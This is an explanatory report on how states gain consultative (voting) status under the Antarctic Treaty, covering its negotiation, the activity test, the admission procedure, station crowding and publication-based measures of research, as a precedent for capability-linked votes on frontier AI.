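# Consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty, and whether votes on frontier AI could be tied to capability

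## What is consultative status, and why was it created?

Consultative status is the right of a state to take part in decisions under the Antarctic Treaty, the 1959 agreement that reserves the region south of 60° South for peaceful purposes and guarantees freedom of scientific research there. Any member of the United Nations may join the treaty, but joining does not in itself give a state a vote. The twelve original signatories, which negotiated the treaty, hold consultative status permanently. An acceding state, one that joined later, holds it only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, a requirement called the activity test.

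The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty counts 58 parties: the original twelve and 46 states that acceded later. The original twelve are Consultative Parties, as are 17 of the acceding states, which were recognized for their research, for a total of 29. The other 29, the Non-Consultative Parties, may attend the annual Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM) but have no part in its decisions. Decisions require consensus, meaning that a proposal passes when no Consultative Party formally objects, so each Consultative Party's vote is in effect a right to block.

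The activity test is a capability condition, meaning a rule that gives a state a say because of what it can do, or does, in the field the rule covers. A treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could contain one too. Could governments tie votes on frontier AI to demonstrated capability, as the Antarctic powers tied theirs to demonstrated research, and what would probably happen if they did?

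### The quarrel over the continent

Seven of the original signatories claim territory in Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom claim much of the same land. The British claim covers all of the Argentine one and all but the westernmost ten degrees of the Chilean one (Hayton, 1960, *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*). The United States and the Soviet Union had no formal claims, but both reserved the right to make one. The United States and Russia still reserve that right, according to *Antarctic Treaty*, a summary by the arms-control organisation NTI.

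The dispute escalated between 1943 and 1948, when Britain, Argentina, Chile and the United States all sent military expeditions to Antarctica. Marie Jacobsson, a lawyer at the Swedish foreign ministry, describes the diplomacy in a chapter of Berkman, Lang and colleagues (2011), *Science Diplomacy*. The US government was embarrassed that three friendly governments were at odds, and feared that the Soviet Union would exploit the dispute.

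Its first remedy, in 1948, was for the seven claimants and the United States to pool their claims and govern the continent jointly. In one version, a commission would decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. No claimant was willing to merge its claim into a shared one, but two ideas from that year lasted. The American drafters considered admitting other states with a "legitimate interest" in Antarctica, judged by their past activity there. Jacobsson treats this as a forerunner of the activity test. A Chilean negotiator, Professor Escudero, suggested freezing everyone's legal position for five or ten years, so that nothing a state did in Antarctica during that time would help or harm a claim.

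The American plan was also meant to keep the Soviet Union out, but it failed to do so. In June 1950 the Soviet government told the governments concerned that it would not recognise any Antarctic regime settled without its participation.

By the mid-1950s there was also concern that the Cold War would bring weapons to Antarctica. In 1956 India tried to put Antarctica on the agenda of the UN General Assembly, apparently because it was worried about nuclear testing there. Gaston (1996), in *New Zealand and the Antarctic Treaty 1945 to 1961*, a thesis based on New Zealand's foreign-ministry files, found that New Zealand's most essential interest was keeping hostile forces off the continent. The United States wanted a ban on military use to apply only in peacetime, because it might need to control the Drake Passage, between Antarctica and South America, if a war closed the Panama Canal.

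On the usual account, science got the talks moving. The International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated research under a committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions, ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries took part in its Antarctic work under a gentlemen's agreement that nobody would gain politically from it. The agreement lapsed when the programme ended. Hayton noted that from 1 January 1959 until a treaty came into force, a state's activities in Antarctica would again get "full credit" towards territorial claims. This gave the governments a reason to hurry.

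Historians disagree about how much science contributed to the treaty. Jacobsson thinks political effort alone had got nowhere until the Geophysical Year moved the question from diplomacy to science. Bulkeley (2009), in *The political origins of the Antarctic Treaty*, calls the story that the programme created the treaty a "creation myth", part important truth and part misinformation. The ideas of freezing claims and of an activity criterion had both been written down by 1948, which gives Bulkeley some support. The Geophysical Year more clearly contributed a working example of cooperation and a list of countries to invite.

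### Who got an invitation

On 2 May 1958 the United States invited the seven claimants, along with Belgium, Japan, South Africa and the Soviet Union, to negotiate a treaty. All eleven had sponsored Antarctic research in the Geophysical Year, according to Time's *The Antarctic Thaw over the Ice*, a report from the opening of the conference.

The list of invited countries was a rough measure of Antarctic activity. South Africa was invited although, by Hayton's account, its work had not gone beyond sub-Antarctic islands. Poland sent a party to Antarctica in 1958–59 in collaboration with the Soviet programme and asked to attend the conference, but did not get a seat. The Soviet Union proposed opening the conference to every country that wished to come. No other country supported the proposal, and the United States answered that the host would decide on invitations.

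The politics behind the list are clearer in the U.S. Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, a confidential attachment to the American delegation's instructions for the 1959 conference. It classed the seven claimants and the Soviet Union as "essential" parties, without whose signatures the United States should not sign. The participation of Belgium, Japan and South Africa was only "in the U.S. interest". Belgium and South Africa had insisted as early as 1948 on a place in any settlement. It seems fair to infer that politics had already determined the core of the group, and that the Geophysical Year supplied a respectable principle for it.

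### What the twelve agreed

The twelve held 60 preparatory meetings in Washington between June 1958 and October 1959, then a formal conference that ended with the treaty's signing on 1 December 1959. It entered into force on 23 June 1961. The official text, in the UK Foreign Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), has fourteen short articles, four of which matter most for consultative status.

Article IV leaves existing claims as they were. No party gives up a claim, or a "basis of claim", by joining, and none has to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and no activity in Antarctica can support or weaken one. This is Escudero's freeze without the five- or ten-year limit. The negotiations nearly failed over it because the Soviet Union wanted to deal with claims separately. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Casey and the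 Antarctic Treaty negotiations* credits the Australian foreign minister, Richard Casey, with changing Soviet minds through a private conversation at a conference in Queensland in March 1959 and a letter afterwards. Because of Article IV, a state that builds a station may gain a vote under the activity test but no claim to territory.

Consultative status carries rights outside the meetings as well. Under Article VII, Consultative Parties may send observers to inspect any station, ship or installation in Antarctica at any time. Non-Consultative Parties have no such right, although they must announce their expeditions in advance and keep their own stations open to inspection. Under Article XII, the Consultative Parties can change the treaty at any time if they all agree. Hayton observed that a party without consultative status could take part in that process only by attending a review conference,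 which a Consultative Party could call once the treaty had been in force for thirty years.

Under Article IX, representatives of the twelve, and of any acceding state that passes the activity test, meet "at suitable intervals and places" to exchange information and recommend measures to their governments. A measure takes effect only when every government entitled to attend has approved it. Hayton noticed that the treaty had no formula for reaching a decision in the meeting itself. Pannatier (1994), in *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty*, describes the practice as unanimity first among the delegates and then among their governments. Jacobsson concludes that the claimant states rejected every procedure that did not give them a veto, which is also why the two-thirds majority of 1948 was never revived.

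The arrangement deliberately had no council, staff or headquarters, and the secretariat in Buenos Aires dates only from 2004. Pannatier attributes this to claimants such as Argentina, Australia and Chile, which resisted any international organisation because others might read it as a sign that Antarctica had become international territory. Gaston's files support this for Australia. When New Zealand's prime minister, Walter Nash, suggested that claimants might give up their claims to an international regime with UN links, Australian officials called his ideas "highly unpalatable". Periodic meetings of governments, each with a veto, did not threaten anyone's sovereignty.

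### Open accession, reserved decisions

Accession, the question of which other states could join, was one of the two issues that came closest to wrecking the conference. (The other was nuclear explosions.) Gaston records a wide spread of opening positions in the preparatory talks:

| State | What it proposed |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Any country may join |
| Chile | No accession clause at all |
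| United States | No clause, but a statement that the treaty would not discriminate against outsiders |
| United Kingdom | No clause, but a protocol on what to do if outsiders ignored the treaty's principles |
| Australia | Accession for countries with a genuine interest in Antarctic research |
| Japan | Accession for members of the UN and its agencies that two-thirds of the twelve accept, with consultative status depending on scientific record and ability to carry out the treaty |

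The argument for a closed treaty was mostly about votes. New Zealand's officials feared that under the Soviet proposal many of Moscow's allies would join, and that most voters would then have no real interest in Antarctica. Chile, Argentina and France worried about their own standing in a larger group. The Americans were also concerned about communist China, which they did not recognise and which did not hold China's seat at the UN until 1971. The U.S. Department of State ruled out accession by countries outside the UN and its agencies, and by countries with "a merely political interest in Antarctica".

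A closed treaty, though, would not bind states outside it. The Americans wanted reasonable assurance that outsiders would not militarise the continent or ignore the right of inspection, and New Zealand thought it best to have as many states as possible under the treaty's principles. India had also raised Antarctica at the UN again in July 1958, and the twelve governments would have found it hard to defend to the rest of the world a treaty that settled the continent's future and let no one else join.

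New Zealand, which had been siding with the Americans, drafted a compromise. The American, Soviet and Japanese representatives praised it in October 1959, and Gaston judges that it became the basis of the final clause. In its instructions for the conference, New Zealand favoured opening accession to members of the UN and its agencies, with no test of Antarctic activity, but leaving the running of the treaty to the twelve negotiating states and to later arrivals who were "suitably qualified" by their record on the continent.

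The treaty followed that outline. Under Article XIII, any UN member may accede, and any other state may accede if all the Consultative Parties agree to invite it. Under Article IX(2), an acceding state gets a vote only once it conducts substantial research, for example by establishing a station or sending an expedition. So a country with only a political interest could still join and accept the treaty's obligations, but it would have no power over the treaty's decisions.

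The twelve did not apply the test to themselves. New Zealand's reason is on record. It expected the original signatories to keep their places however little they did in future, and it wanted a voice in Antarctic affairs without having to pay for expeditions. It had a poor record of activity in its own claim, the Ross Dependency. The other eleven may have reasoned the same way, but that is a guess. Claimants had an additional motive, since a state that could lose its seat by cutting its research budget could also lose its veto over land it regarded as its own.

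New Zealand got only part of what it wanted. Its negotiators had asked for criteria clear enough that a newcomer could be admitted without a vote or the risk of a veto. The final text instead has the word "substantial" and two examples, and, as Pannatier points out, doesn't specify who decides whether a state has done enough. The Consultative Parties did not have to settle that until 1977, when Poland became the first acceding state to apply for a vote. The procedure they adopted to deal with its application gave each of them a veto.

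## How does a state that joins later gain a vote?

An acceding state gains a vote when every Consultative Party agrees that it has passed the activity test. The Consultative Parties made this rule when Poland applied in 1977.

Poland acceded to the treaty on 8 June 1961, two weeks before it came into force, but spent the next sixteen years outside the meetings. Non-Consultative Parties could not attend until 1983, as Pannatier notes. In February 1977 Poland opened a permanent research station, Henryk Arctowski, on King George Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula. Under Article IX(2), a state that does enough research "shall be entitled" to send representatives, so on a literal reading Poland could have decided for itself that it qualified and gone to the next meeting. When the twelve original parties discussed newcomers in 1964, they agreed only to urge any new member of the meetings to accept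 the measures already in force.

The twelve governments met in London on 25, 27 and 29 July 1977 to settle the matter. Britain wanted the members to "admit" applicants. The United States wanted them to "acknowledge" that an applicant had met the treaty's condition, according to the international lawyer Akiho Shibata (2024), in *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process*. The governments adopted the American wording but required all the Consultative Parties to agree to the acknowledgement. This gave Britain much of what it wanted, since one objection would keep an applicant out.

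*Operation of the Antarctic Treaty System*, a handbook chapter that reprints the meetings' records, includes the text the members adopted. They based their power to examine applicants on Article X, under which every party undertakes to make "appropriate efforts" to see that nobody acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles. This is a weak basis for a veto because Article X applies to all parties, not just the Consultative Parties, and concerns what people do in Antarctica rather than who votes.

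The Consultative Parties then applied the new procedure to Poland. They cited its station, its approval of every measure from the first eight Consultative Meetings, and an inspection that had found nothing contrary to the treaty. On 29 July Poland became the thirteenth Consultative Party.

Under the last clause of the 1977 decision, only a unanimous decision of the Consultative Parties can change the procedure for judging applicants. A single government can therefore block a change to the procedure, just as it can block an applicant. A 1997 revision kept the clause.

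### The procedure step by step

The Consultative Parties revised the rules in 1997, 2005 and 2017, but the main steps are still those of 1977:

1. The applicant notifies the United States, the treaty's depositary (the government that keeps its official documents), that it considers itself entitled to consultative status. It encloses evidence of its past research and its plans.
2. The United States sends the notification and the evidence to the other Consultative Parties.
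3. The Consultative Parties examine the evidence. They may make enquiries and inspect the applicant's stations, and they may urge it to declare that it will approve the measures already in force.
4. The government hosting the next Consultative Meeting puts the application on the agenda. Before 1997 the host had to call a special meeting within twelve months instead.
5. If no Consultative Party objects, the meeting adopts a Decision acknowledging that the applicant has met the requirements.

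An application can stall at the fourth step before anyone considers its merits, as Colombia's did in 2026. Its request met a procedural problem over its place on the agenda for the May meeting in Hiroshima and now waits for the 2027 meeting, according to the Chilean law professor Luis Valentín Ferrada (2026) in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*.

The fifth step, the acknowledgement of a new member, takes effect at once, whereas an ordinary measure can wait years for the last government's approval. The treaty has no provision for this, and Pannatier infers that governments must give their delegates the authority in advance. Since 1995 the meetings have had a separate category of text, the "Decision", for internal matters that need no later approval, and the 1997 revision placed acknowledgements in it.

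### What an applicant has to show

In 1987 the United States proposed a list of information that would help the members judge an application, and the meeting accepted it. An applicant should supply complete descriptions of:

- its past scientific programmes and activities in Antarctica, including published results;
- its current and planned programmes, and how they relate to long-term scientific objectives;
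- how it plans, manages and carries out this work, and which institutions take part.

Some Non-Consultative Parties worried that a list of things to submit might lead to a stricter reading of Article IX. The meeting answered that the guidelines could not affect the article or any party's right to interpret it.

The list covers paperwork but sets no threshold and gives no guidance on how to weigh what the applicant sends. *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status* (2016), a comparison of countries' Antarctic research output, points out this gap. An unsuccessful application in 2016 led several members to ask for proper criteria, and the meeting set up a working group. The result was Decision 2 (2017), which has annexed guidelines on the procedure and the evidence.

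The 2017 guidelines added the output of an applicant's scientists, such as peer-reviewed papers, to the evidence for consultative status. Shibata asks whether this is "a major deviation" from the treaty. Article IX(2) calls for substantial research activity "there", meaning in Antarctica, which suggests fieldwork and national expeditions rather than articles that someone could write at home from other countries' data. But the guidelines did not set an amount of research that guarantees a vote. Ferrada judges that they organise the procedure and the evidence but leave the final decision as political as before.

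The Environmental Protocol's condition is much easier to check. Since the Protocol came into force on 14 January 1998, Article 22(4) has barred the Consultative Parties from accepting a state as a new Consultative Party unless it has joined the Protocol. Decision 4 (2005) added that an applicant must also have approved all of the Protocol's annexes that are in force.

Bulgaria was the first to meet the new condition. It had told the 1997 meeting that it was interested in consultative status, and the members agreed to return to the matter once it met the conditions. It deposited its accession to the Protocol on 21 April 1998, and the Protocol came into force for Bulgaria on 21 May. The next Consultative Meeting opened in Tromsø on 25 May, and the members granted Bulgaria consultative status there.

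Approval of earlier measures is a softer condition on paper, because the members may only "urge" an applicant to declare that it intends to approve them. In practice they have pressed harder. When East Germany and Italy applied in 1987, Italy at first declared only that it would abide by the measures in force. Before the members decided, both governments "clarified" through the United States that they intended to approve the measures formally. Pannatier found such a declaration in every application up to the early 1990s.

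Shibata defends the practice because all Consultative Parties, old and new, should operate in Antarctica under the same rules. The argument is sound, but the follow-through was poor. A table in *Operation of the Antarctic Treaty System*, which covers approvals up to 2001, shows none by Sweden, Finland, Ecuador, the Netherlands or Bulgaria for any measure from the first twelve meetings. Sweden, Finland and Ecuador had all said they intended to approve those in force. Once a state had its vote, the others had no obvious way to make it do what it had said it would.

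### A right or a favour?

Lawyers have disagreed since the 1970s about what the Consultative Parties are doing when they "acknowledge" a newcomer. Pannatier sets out the main positions.

Roberts, in 1978, and Auburn, in 1982, suggested that Article IX(2) could give a state that conducts substantial research an automatic right to a seat at the next meeting, even without the existing members' consent. The text favours this reading, because Article XIII expressly requires the consent of all Consultative Parties before a state outside the UN can accede, and the drafters put no such requirement in Article IX(2). Bos, in 1989, thought it "highly doubtful" that the 1977 procedure complied with the treaty.

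Sahurie replied in 1992 that it is unrealistic to expect the Consultative Parties to let others take part without their agreement. That is probably true, but it is a point about power and does not answer the legal question.

Watts, also writing in 1992, had a better answer. An applicant cannot sensibly judge its own research and "just turn up" at the next meeting, but the members cannot set up an admission procedure that might take away a right the treaty confers. So, in Watts's account, the members check whether the applicant has met the condition and acknowledge that it has. The right to a vote then comes from the treaty itself, not from the members admitting the applicant. This is also the best explanation of why the members have kept the word "acknowledge".

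Watts's account works well if the condition is a matter of fact, such as whether a state has a station. But whether a state's research is "substantial" is a judgement, and under consensus each Consultative Party makes that judgement for itself.

The practice also looks more like granting a status than acknowledging one. Pannatier found that consultative status has always begun on the day the members accepted the application. If they were only confirming a status the applicant already had, it should date from when the applicant opened its station or sent out its first expedition.

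The evidence from 1989 is harder to interpret. That October the members could not agree that Ecuador and the Netherlands had done enough research, so they postponed both applications. Thirteen months later they accepted both. Ecuador had opened a station in between, so in its case the delay could have been an honest assessment of the evidence. Pannatier nevertheless concludes that the members decide case by case, taking the applicant's influence into account, and thinks they were wise not to commit themselves to either theory, which left them room for policy.

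Whether a vote is a right or a favour affects when members can refuse one. Shibata holds that the right depends on the scientific criteria "and nothing else". On that view, a Consultative Party that objects for another reason is denying the applicant something it is owed. If a vote is a favour, a member can refuse it for any reason or none. The question became a practical one in the 2020s, when many members cited political circumstances in declining to accept Belarus.

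A rejected applicant has little chance of getting a court ruling. Bush, who compiled a collection of Antarctic legal documents, thought such a dispute would probably fall under Article XI, which lets a case go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents. A state that blocked an application could therefore also block the lawsuit. Pannatier thought the only legal remedy was to amend Article IX(2), but considered that very unlikely because no state wanted to put the whole regime at risk by calling a review conference. So whichever reading of the text is better, an applicant has to assume that the members can withhold a vote.

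### The seventeen admissions

The dates up to 1990 in this table follow Pannatier's list, and Ukraine's admission date comes from a 2005 United Nations report.

| State | Acceded | Gained a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | June 1961 | July 1977 |
| Germany (as West Germany) | February 1979 | March 1981 |
| Brazil | May 1975 | September 1983 |
| India | August 1983 | September 1983 |
| China | June 1983 | October 1985 |
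| Uruguay | January 1980 | October 1985 |
| Italy | March 1981 | October 1987 |
| Spain | March 1982 | September 1988 |
| Sweden | April 1984 | September 1988 |
| Finland | May 1984 | October 1989 |
| Peru | April 1981 | October 1989 |
| South Korea | November 1986 | October 1989 |
| Ecuador | September 1987 | November 1990 |
| Netherlands | March 1967 | November 1990 |
| Bulgaria | September 1978 | June 1998 |
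| Ukraine | October 1992 | May 2004 |
| Czech Republic | June 1962 (as Czechoslovakia) | April 2014 |

An eighteenth state, East Germany, acceded in November 1974 and gained a vote in October 1987, on the same day as Italy. Its separate seat ended with German unification in 1990.

The gap between accession and consultative status ranges from 24 days for India to 23 years for the Netherlands, and is longer for the Czech Republic if one counts from Czechoslovakia's accession. The gap depends mostly on when a state built up its research and chose to apply. India had sent expeditions before it joined the treaty, and applied on the day it acceded. The members' deliberations were usually short. West Germany's application took about five months and Sweden's about six. Peru's took a year and a half, partly because Peru asked the members to wait until its second expedition had finished.

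Twelve of the seventeen states gained their votes between 1983 and 1990, and only three have done so since. Each admission also added a government that could object to the next one. Poland needed the agreement of 12 governments, Ecuador and the Netherlands needed 24, and an applicant today needs 29.

A state that gains a vote can veto the measures of every later meeting, as well as new applicants. India gained its vote on 12 September 1983, the day before the twelfth Consultative Meeting opened in Canberra. That meeting recommended eight measures, and some eighteen years later the handbook's table shows India's approval as the only one still missing for them.

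### Permanent and conditional seats

An original signatory could close its stations, cancel its expeditions and go on blocking proposals indefinitely. An acceding state's vote depends on continued research.

The members did not always spell this condition out. When they acknowledged Poland in 1977 and West Germany in 1981, they mentioned only a "right" to appoint representatives. In every acknowledgement from Brazil and India in 1983 to Bulgaria in 1998, they added that the entitlement lasts while the state continues to show its interest. The change probably made no legal difference, since Article IX(2) applies to Poland and Germany too.

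The requirement to keep doing research has made little practical difference. The treaty has no mechanism for reviewing whether a member still does enough, and as of 2016 the parties had never agreed on one, according to *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status*. Removing a member would require consensus, so the member itself would have to agree, which is unlikely. The only member ever to lose its seat is East Germany, which lost it when the country ceased to exist.

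In theory, the literal reading of Article IX(2) offers a way round this. If a vote follows automatically from research, it should also lapse automatically when the research stops, without a decision by the other members. But somebody would still have to establish that the research was no longer substantial, and the host of the next meeting would have to turn away a government that had taken part in the last one. The 1977 procedure covers only how a state gains a vote, so a member that cut its Antarctic programme to almost nothing would no longer meet the condition but would very likely keep its vote.

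## What counts as substantial research, and how have states met the test?

The treaty gives two examples of substantial research, a scientific station and an expedition, so a single serious expedition might be enough under its wording. In practice, most applicants have relied on a station, though some had done little research compared with the scale of their facilities.

### Why a station became the proof

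Poland set the pattern that later applicants copied. It qualified in 1977 with its new Arctowski station and, according to *Achieving Consultative Party Status* (2017), an editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, three years of research. In 1992 the lawyer Sahurie described a permanent station as a requirement in practice. Pannatier, who cites Sahurie, adds that the members did not accept joint expeditions with other countries as sufficient evidence of interest. That made the treaty's second example, sending an expedition, of little use, because few countries without a base in the far south could mount one alone.

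The expectation of a station made sense in the treaty's early years. Credible Antarctic science then needed people on the ice, often through the winter, so a station and a research programme usually went together. A station is also easy to check, because another government can find it on a map and send inspectors, whereas someone has to read research to judge it.

The Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR), the international body that coordinates research there and advises the treaty meetings, was the obvious choice to judge an applicant's science. It refused every request for an opinion on the quality of that science because it thought the job too political. In 2005 the members invited SCAR to audit research stations on site, but it decided that a non-governmental science body could not do that, according to *Science versus politics in judging Consultative Status* (2007), another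 editorial in the same journal.

The members did not always enforce the expectation that an applicant have a station. Brazil and India gained their votes in 1983 although neither had one when it applied. Pannatier attributes this to their influence as leading developing countries in a year when the UN General Assembly took up the question of who should run Antarctica. Uruguay, Peru and Ecuador had less bargaining power, but each built a base, and Argentina and Chile backed their applications. Pannatier considers the quality of their science questionable and quotes Elzinga and Bohlin's remark that what scientists study hardly matters to politicians, as long as the scientists are on the continent doing something that can pass for significant research.

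Pannatier also found that the research of Poland and West Germany, the first two applicants, was significantly better than that of later ones such as Brazil, India, China, Uruguay and Ecuador. So the scientific standard fell during the 1980s, while the demand for a building mostly remained. Auburn had complained in 1982 that this "high entry fee" discouraged developing countries from joining the treaty, since they would have no say after joining.

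### Crowding on the South Shetland Islands

A government that wants a station mainly to gain a vote has good reason to build a cheap one in the easiest place to reach, the South Shetland Islands off the Antarctic Peninsula, which include King George Island. A base deep in the interior might produce more original science, but it would cost far more and would not necessarily count for more in the application. By the early 1990s, Pannatier wrote, the few accessible areas were "overcrowded with stations".

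By 2016, about half of all research stations stood on the northern Peninsula and its offshore islands, according to *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status*, Andrew Gray and Kevin Hughes's comparison of research output. Most stations need ice-free ground near the coast, which is scarce in Antarctica and holds the richest habitats on land, including penguin colonies and the beaches where seals come ashore. Stations can drive wildlife away, destroy habitat, pollute the ground and bring in foreign species. The damage can be worse where several countries have built close together.

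Crowding also harms science. Small stations on the same island are likely to repeat one another's measurements, and each needs its own support staff. They can also contaminate the environment they are there to study. In a 1989 recommendation on waste, the Consultative Parties acknowledged that Antarctica owes much of its scientific importance to its uncontaminated condition (in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Measures Approved or Recommended Under Article IX*, 1989).

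The members had known about the problem for some time. In 1985 they recommended that countries with neighbouring stations consult one another to avoid interference and cumulative damage. In 1987 they agreed that nobody should put a new station where it would "devalue the programmes of existing stations". In 1989 they urged any government planning a station to prepare a full environmental evaluation first, although the Marine Mammal Commission's text of that year's recommendations is marked "Not in effect".

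These measures called for more considerate building but did not address one of the main reasons governments wanted to build, which was the members' habit of accepting a station as proof of research.

### Ecuador and the Netherlands

On 9 October 1989, the members accepted Peru, South Korea and Finland but postponed the applications of Ecuador and the Netherlands. Those two states therefore had no vote at the regular Consultative Meeting that opened in Paris the same day.

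Ecuador responded to the refusal by opening the Pedro Maldonado station on Greenwich Island, in the South Shetlands, on 2 March 1990, less than five months later. The members accepted Ecuador that November. Its science can hardly have changed much over one southern summer, but it now had a station in the most crowded part of Antarctica. Pannatier also gives weight to the support of Ecuador's Latin American neighbours, so the station may not have been decisive, but other applicants could easily have concluded that it was.

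The Netherlands had no station and did not plan to build one. Its scientists had worked in various parts of Antarctica, some independently and some with other countries' expeditions. It had also developed a programme of environmental impact studies on King George Island, for which it planned to rent a large part of Poland's Arctowski station. Renting would let it study the effects of crowding on the island without adding another station.

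The members accepted the Netherlands on the same day as Ecuador, 19 November 1990. *Achieving Consultative Party Status* attributes the Dutch acceptance to growing concern about environmental damage, which made it possible to argue that an applicant needed neither a station nor a national expedition and should be judged by its past and planned science, including work with other countries. The timing is consistent with this explanation. The 1989 meeting had called for a special meeting in 1990 on protecting the whole Antarctic environment, and governments preparing for it would have found it awkward to reject a country for not building a station.

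Pannatier called the Dutch case an important precedent and thought that a small station on King George Island might no longer be enough to win a vote. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Final Report* for 2006 records that the members, while discussing the excessive concentration of stations, later reaffirmed that a station was "not a pre-condition" for consultative status.

Applicants have been slow to follow the Dutch example. Of the three states that have gained a vote since, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic built stations, and Ukraine took over Britain's Faraday station, now called Vernadsky, in 1996. Their caution is understandable because, under consensus, an applicant has to satisfy whichever member cares most about stations, whatever the meeting as a whole has said.

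### Beds against papers

Gray and Hughes tested whether a country's investment in stations is a good guide to its research. They searched Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, for work published from 2011 to 2015 that mentioned Antarctica, the Southern Ocean or the Ross, Amundsen or Weddell Sea in its title, abstract or keywords. They found 13,701 papers. They screened out studies of *Candida antarctica*, a yeast, which had produced around a thousand false hits in an earlier version of the search.

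They credited each paper to every country with an author on it, then compared each country's total with the number of beds in its stations. Most of the bed figures came from the 2015–16 list kept by the Council of Managers of National Antarctic Programs (COMNAP).

Countries published an average of 6.82 papers per bed over the five years, with a range of 0.29 to 41.30. A country with 50 beds would have published about 15 papers at the lowest rate, 340 at the average rate and more than 2,000 at the highest. The standard deviation was 7.63, larger than the average.

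Among countries publishing more than about a hundred papers a year, those with more beds fairly consistently published more papers. Argentina, Chile and Russia showed a similar relationship but published much less per bed. Argentina and Chile have civilian communities in Antarctica, where many residents are not scientists, and each of the three countries operates at least eleven stations. Among smaller programmes, with fewer than a hundred beds and under a hundred papers, Gray and Hughes found no obvious relationship between beds and papers. New applicants usually have small programmes like these, so the number of beds is least informative in the cases where members most need guidance.

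The Netherlands has the highest ratio, 41.30 papers per bed, mainly because Britain provides all the logistics for the Dutch laboratory at the British station Rothera. The bed count also left out ships and field camps, which raises the ratios of countries that do much of their work at sea. The Dutch ratio therefore shows how much research a country can do with another country's infrastructure, and is not a guide to normal output per bed. The overall finding does not depend on the Dutch case, since the five countries with the highest ratios published between eight and 142 times as many papers per bed as the five with the lowest.

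### Measuring the research itself

If beds are a poor proxy for research, the members could try to measure research directly. Gray and Hughes tried three direct measures on the 29 Consultative Parties, the 24 Non-Consultative Parties of the time and ten countries outside the treaty.

Citations per paper, the usual stand-in for quality, did not distinguish the groups. The averages for small countries also depended too much on single papers. Saudi Arabia averaged 46 citations per Antarctic paper, but one climate modelling study accounted for about 80% of the country's citations.

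The other two measures, the number of Antarctic papers and "national focus", worked better. National focus is Gray and Hughes's term for the percentage of a country's scientific output that concerns Antarctica, and it allows a fairer comparison between large and small countries. The Consultative Parties scored significantly higher on average than the Non-Consultative Parties on both measures. The median Consultative Party figures were 397 Antarctic papers over the five years and a national focus of 0.181%.

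Canada published 713 papers, nearly twice that median. Denmark's national focus, 0.185%, was above the median for that measure. Gray and Hughes also compared Canada, Denmark and Switzerland with the Czech Republic, the newest Consultative Party, which had 153 papers and a national focus of 0.149%. The other three each had more papers, from 213 to 713, and a similar or higher national focus. None had a station in Antarctica.

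This is good evidence that the three countries did as much research as some states that already had a vote, but weaker evidence of where the threshold lies. Half of the Consultative Parties fall below any median, and some scored low on both measures. The Czech Republic had a station as well as its 153 papers, so its admission does not show which of the two persuaded the members.

The same figures show that Taiwan, Mexico, Ireland and Israel, none of them parties to the treaty, each published at least 40 papers, more than some Consultative Parties. Ireland has still not joined, despite a twenty-year campaign by Irish politicians. Hughes and Hughes (2024), in *Ireland and the Antarctic Treaty System*, suggest that the paperwork may look like a poor use of resources when joining brings no vote. Auburn made much the same point about developing countries four decades earlier.

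Gray and Hughes did not want paper counts to be the whole test. They suggested that the members also ask whether an applicant:

- belongs to SCAR and COMNAP;
- has followed the Environmental Protocol in its own activities;
- has joined other countries' expeditions or shared their facilities;
- sends a high proportion of scientists compared with support staff.

They thought Consultative Parties could use the same measures to check whether their own research still justified a vote. The editorial *Science versus politics in judging Consultative Status* had gone further in 2007, proposing that the treaty's secretariat commission regular independent comparisons of the members' publications. Its author doubted that any member would lose its vote, but thought the publicity might push some of them to do better. By then, only Finland had reported the results of an international peer review of its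 programme to a Consultative Meeting.

### Newer figures

Antarctic research has grown since the period that Gray and Hughes studied, though not steadily. Ager and Gray (2022) counted 30,347 Antarctic papers from 2012 to 2021 in Web of Science, another large database, with growth of about 4% a year. Larson, Aksnes and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and emerging trends in Antarctic and Southern Ocean academic publishing 2016-2024*, found 29,831 publications in Scopus. The annual number peaked in 2021 and then fell slightly each year. Individual countries' output changed faster. Chinese output nearly tripled between 2017 and 2024, while US output fell by about a fifth from 2016 to 2024. A pass mark based on the median member would therefore need regular revision, and an applicant could miss it because other countries had published more.

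Canada still ranked high in the newer figures, placing 17th in the world for Antarctic publications in 2022–24, ahead of 13 Consultative Parties, and 13th for papers in the top quarter of journals. Larson and colleagues describe it as the only country in the top 25 without consultative status, but their own chart shows Switzerland, which also lacks that status, in 23rd place.

The standard may have risen. Hughes, Gray and Ager (2024), in *Attainment of consultative status by parties to the Antarctic Treaty*, compared the research output of the five newest Consultative Parties with that of the ten most active Non-Consultative Parties. They concluded that the very low levels of output members accepted more than twenty years ago no longer appear to be enough. This is difficult to confirm from the outcomes, because a refusal based on a higher scientific standard would look much the same from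 outside as one based on a political objection. Canada has failed despite a high output, and in the recent cases, as Ferrada describes them, political judgement affected how members applied the scientific criteria.

### What paper counts would distort

Counting papers instead of stations would stop rewarding states for construction, but it would create new measurement problems and new incentives. Any proxy for capability does this, including those a government might choose for AI.

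Co-authorship complicates counts of each country's papers. Gray and Hughes gave every country on a paper full credit, and the average paper had authors from 1.65 countries, so their 13,701 papers became roughly 22,600 national credits. Larson and colleagues mostly used fractional counting, in which a paper by authors from four countries gives each country a quarter of a credit. The choice of method can reverse a ranking. From 2022 to 2024, France's national research agency, the CNRS, contributed to 664 Antarctic papers and the British Antarctic Survey to 640. Under fractional counting, the Survey's total was 169.7 and the CNRS's was 86.0.

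If votes depended on full counts, a country could raise its score by getting one of its scientists onto as many foreign papers as possible. Fractional counts would penalise collaboration, which the treaty is supposed to encourage. The choice matters a great deal to Canada, which has international co-authors on around 90% of its Antarctic papers. Canada ranked 17th under fractional counting, which suggests that its strong showing in the earlier study was not due only to full credit.

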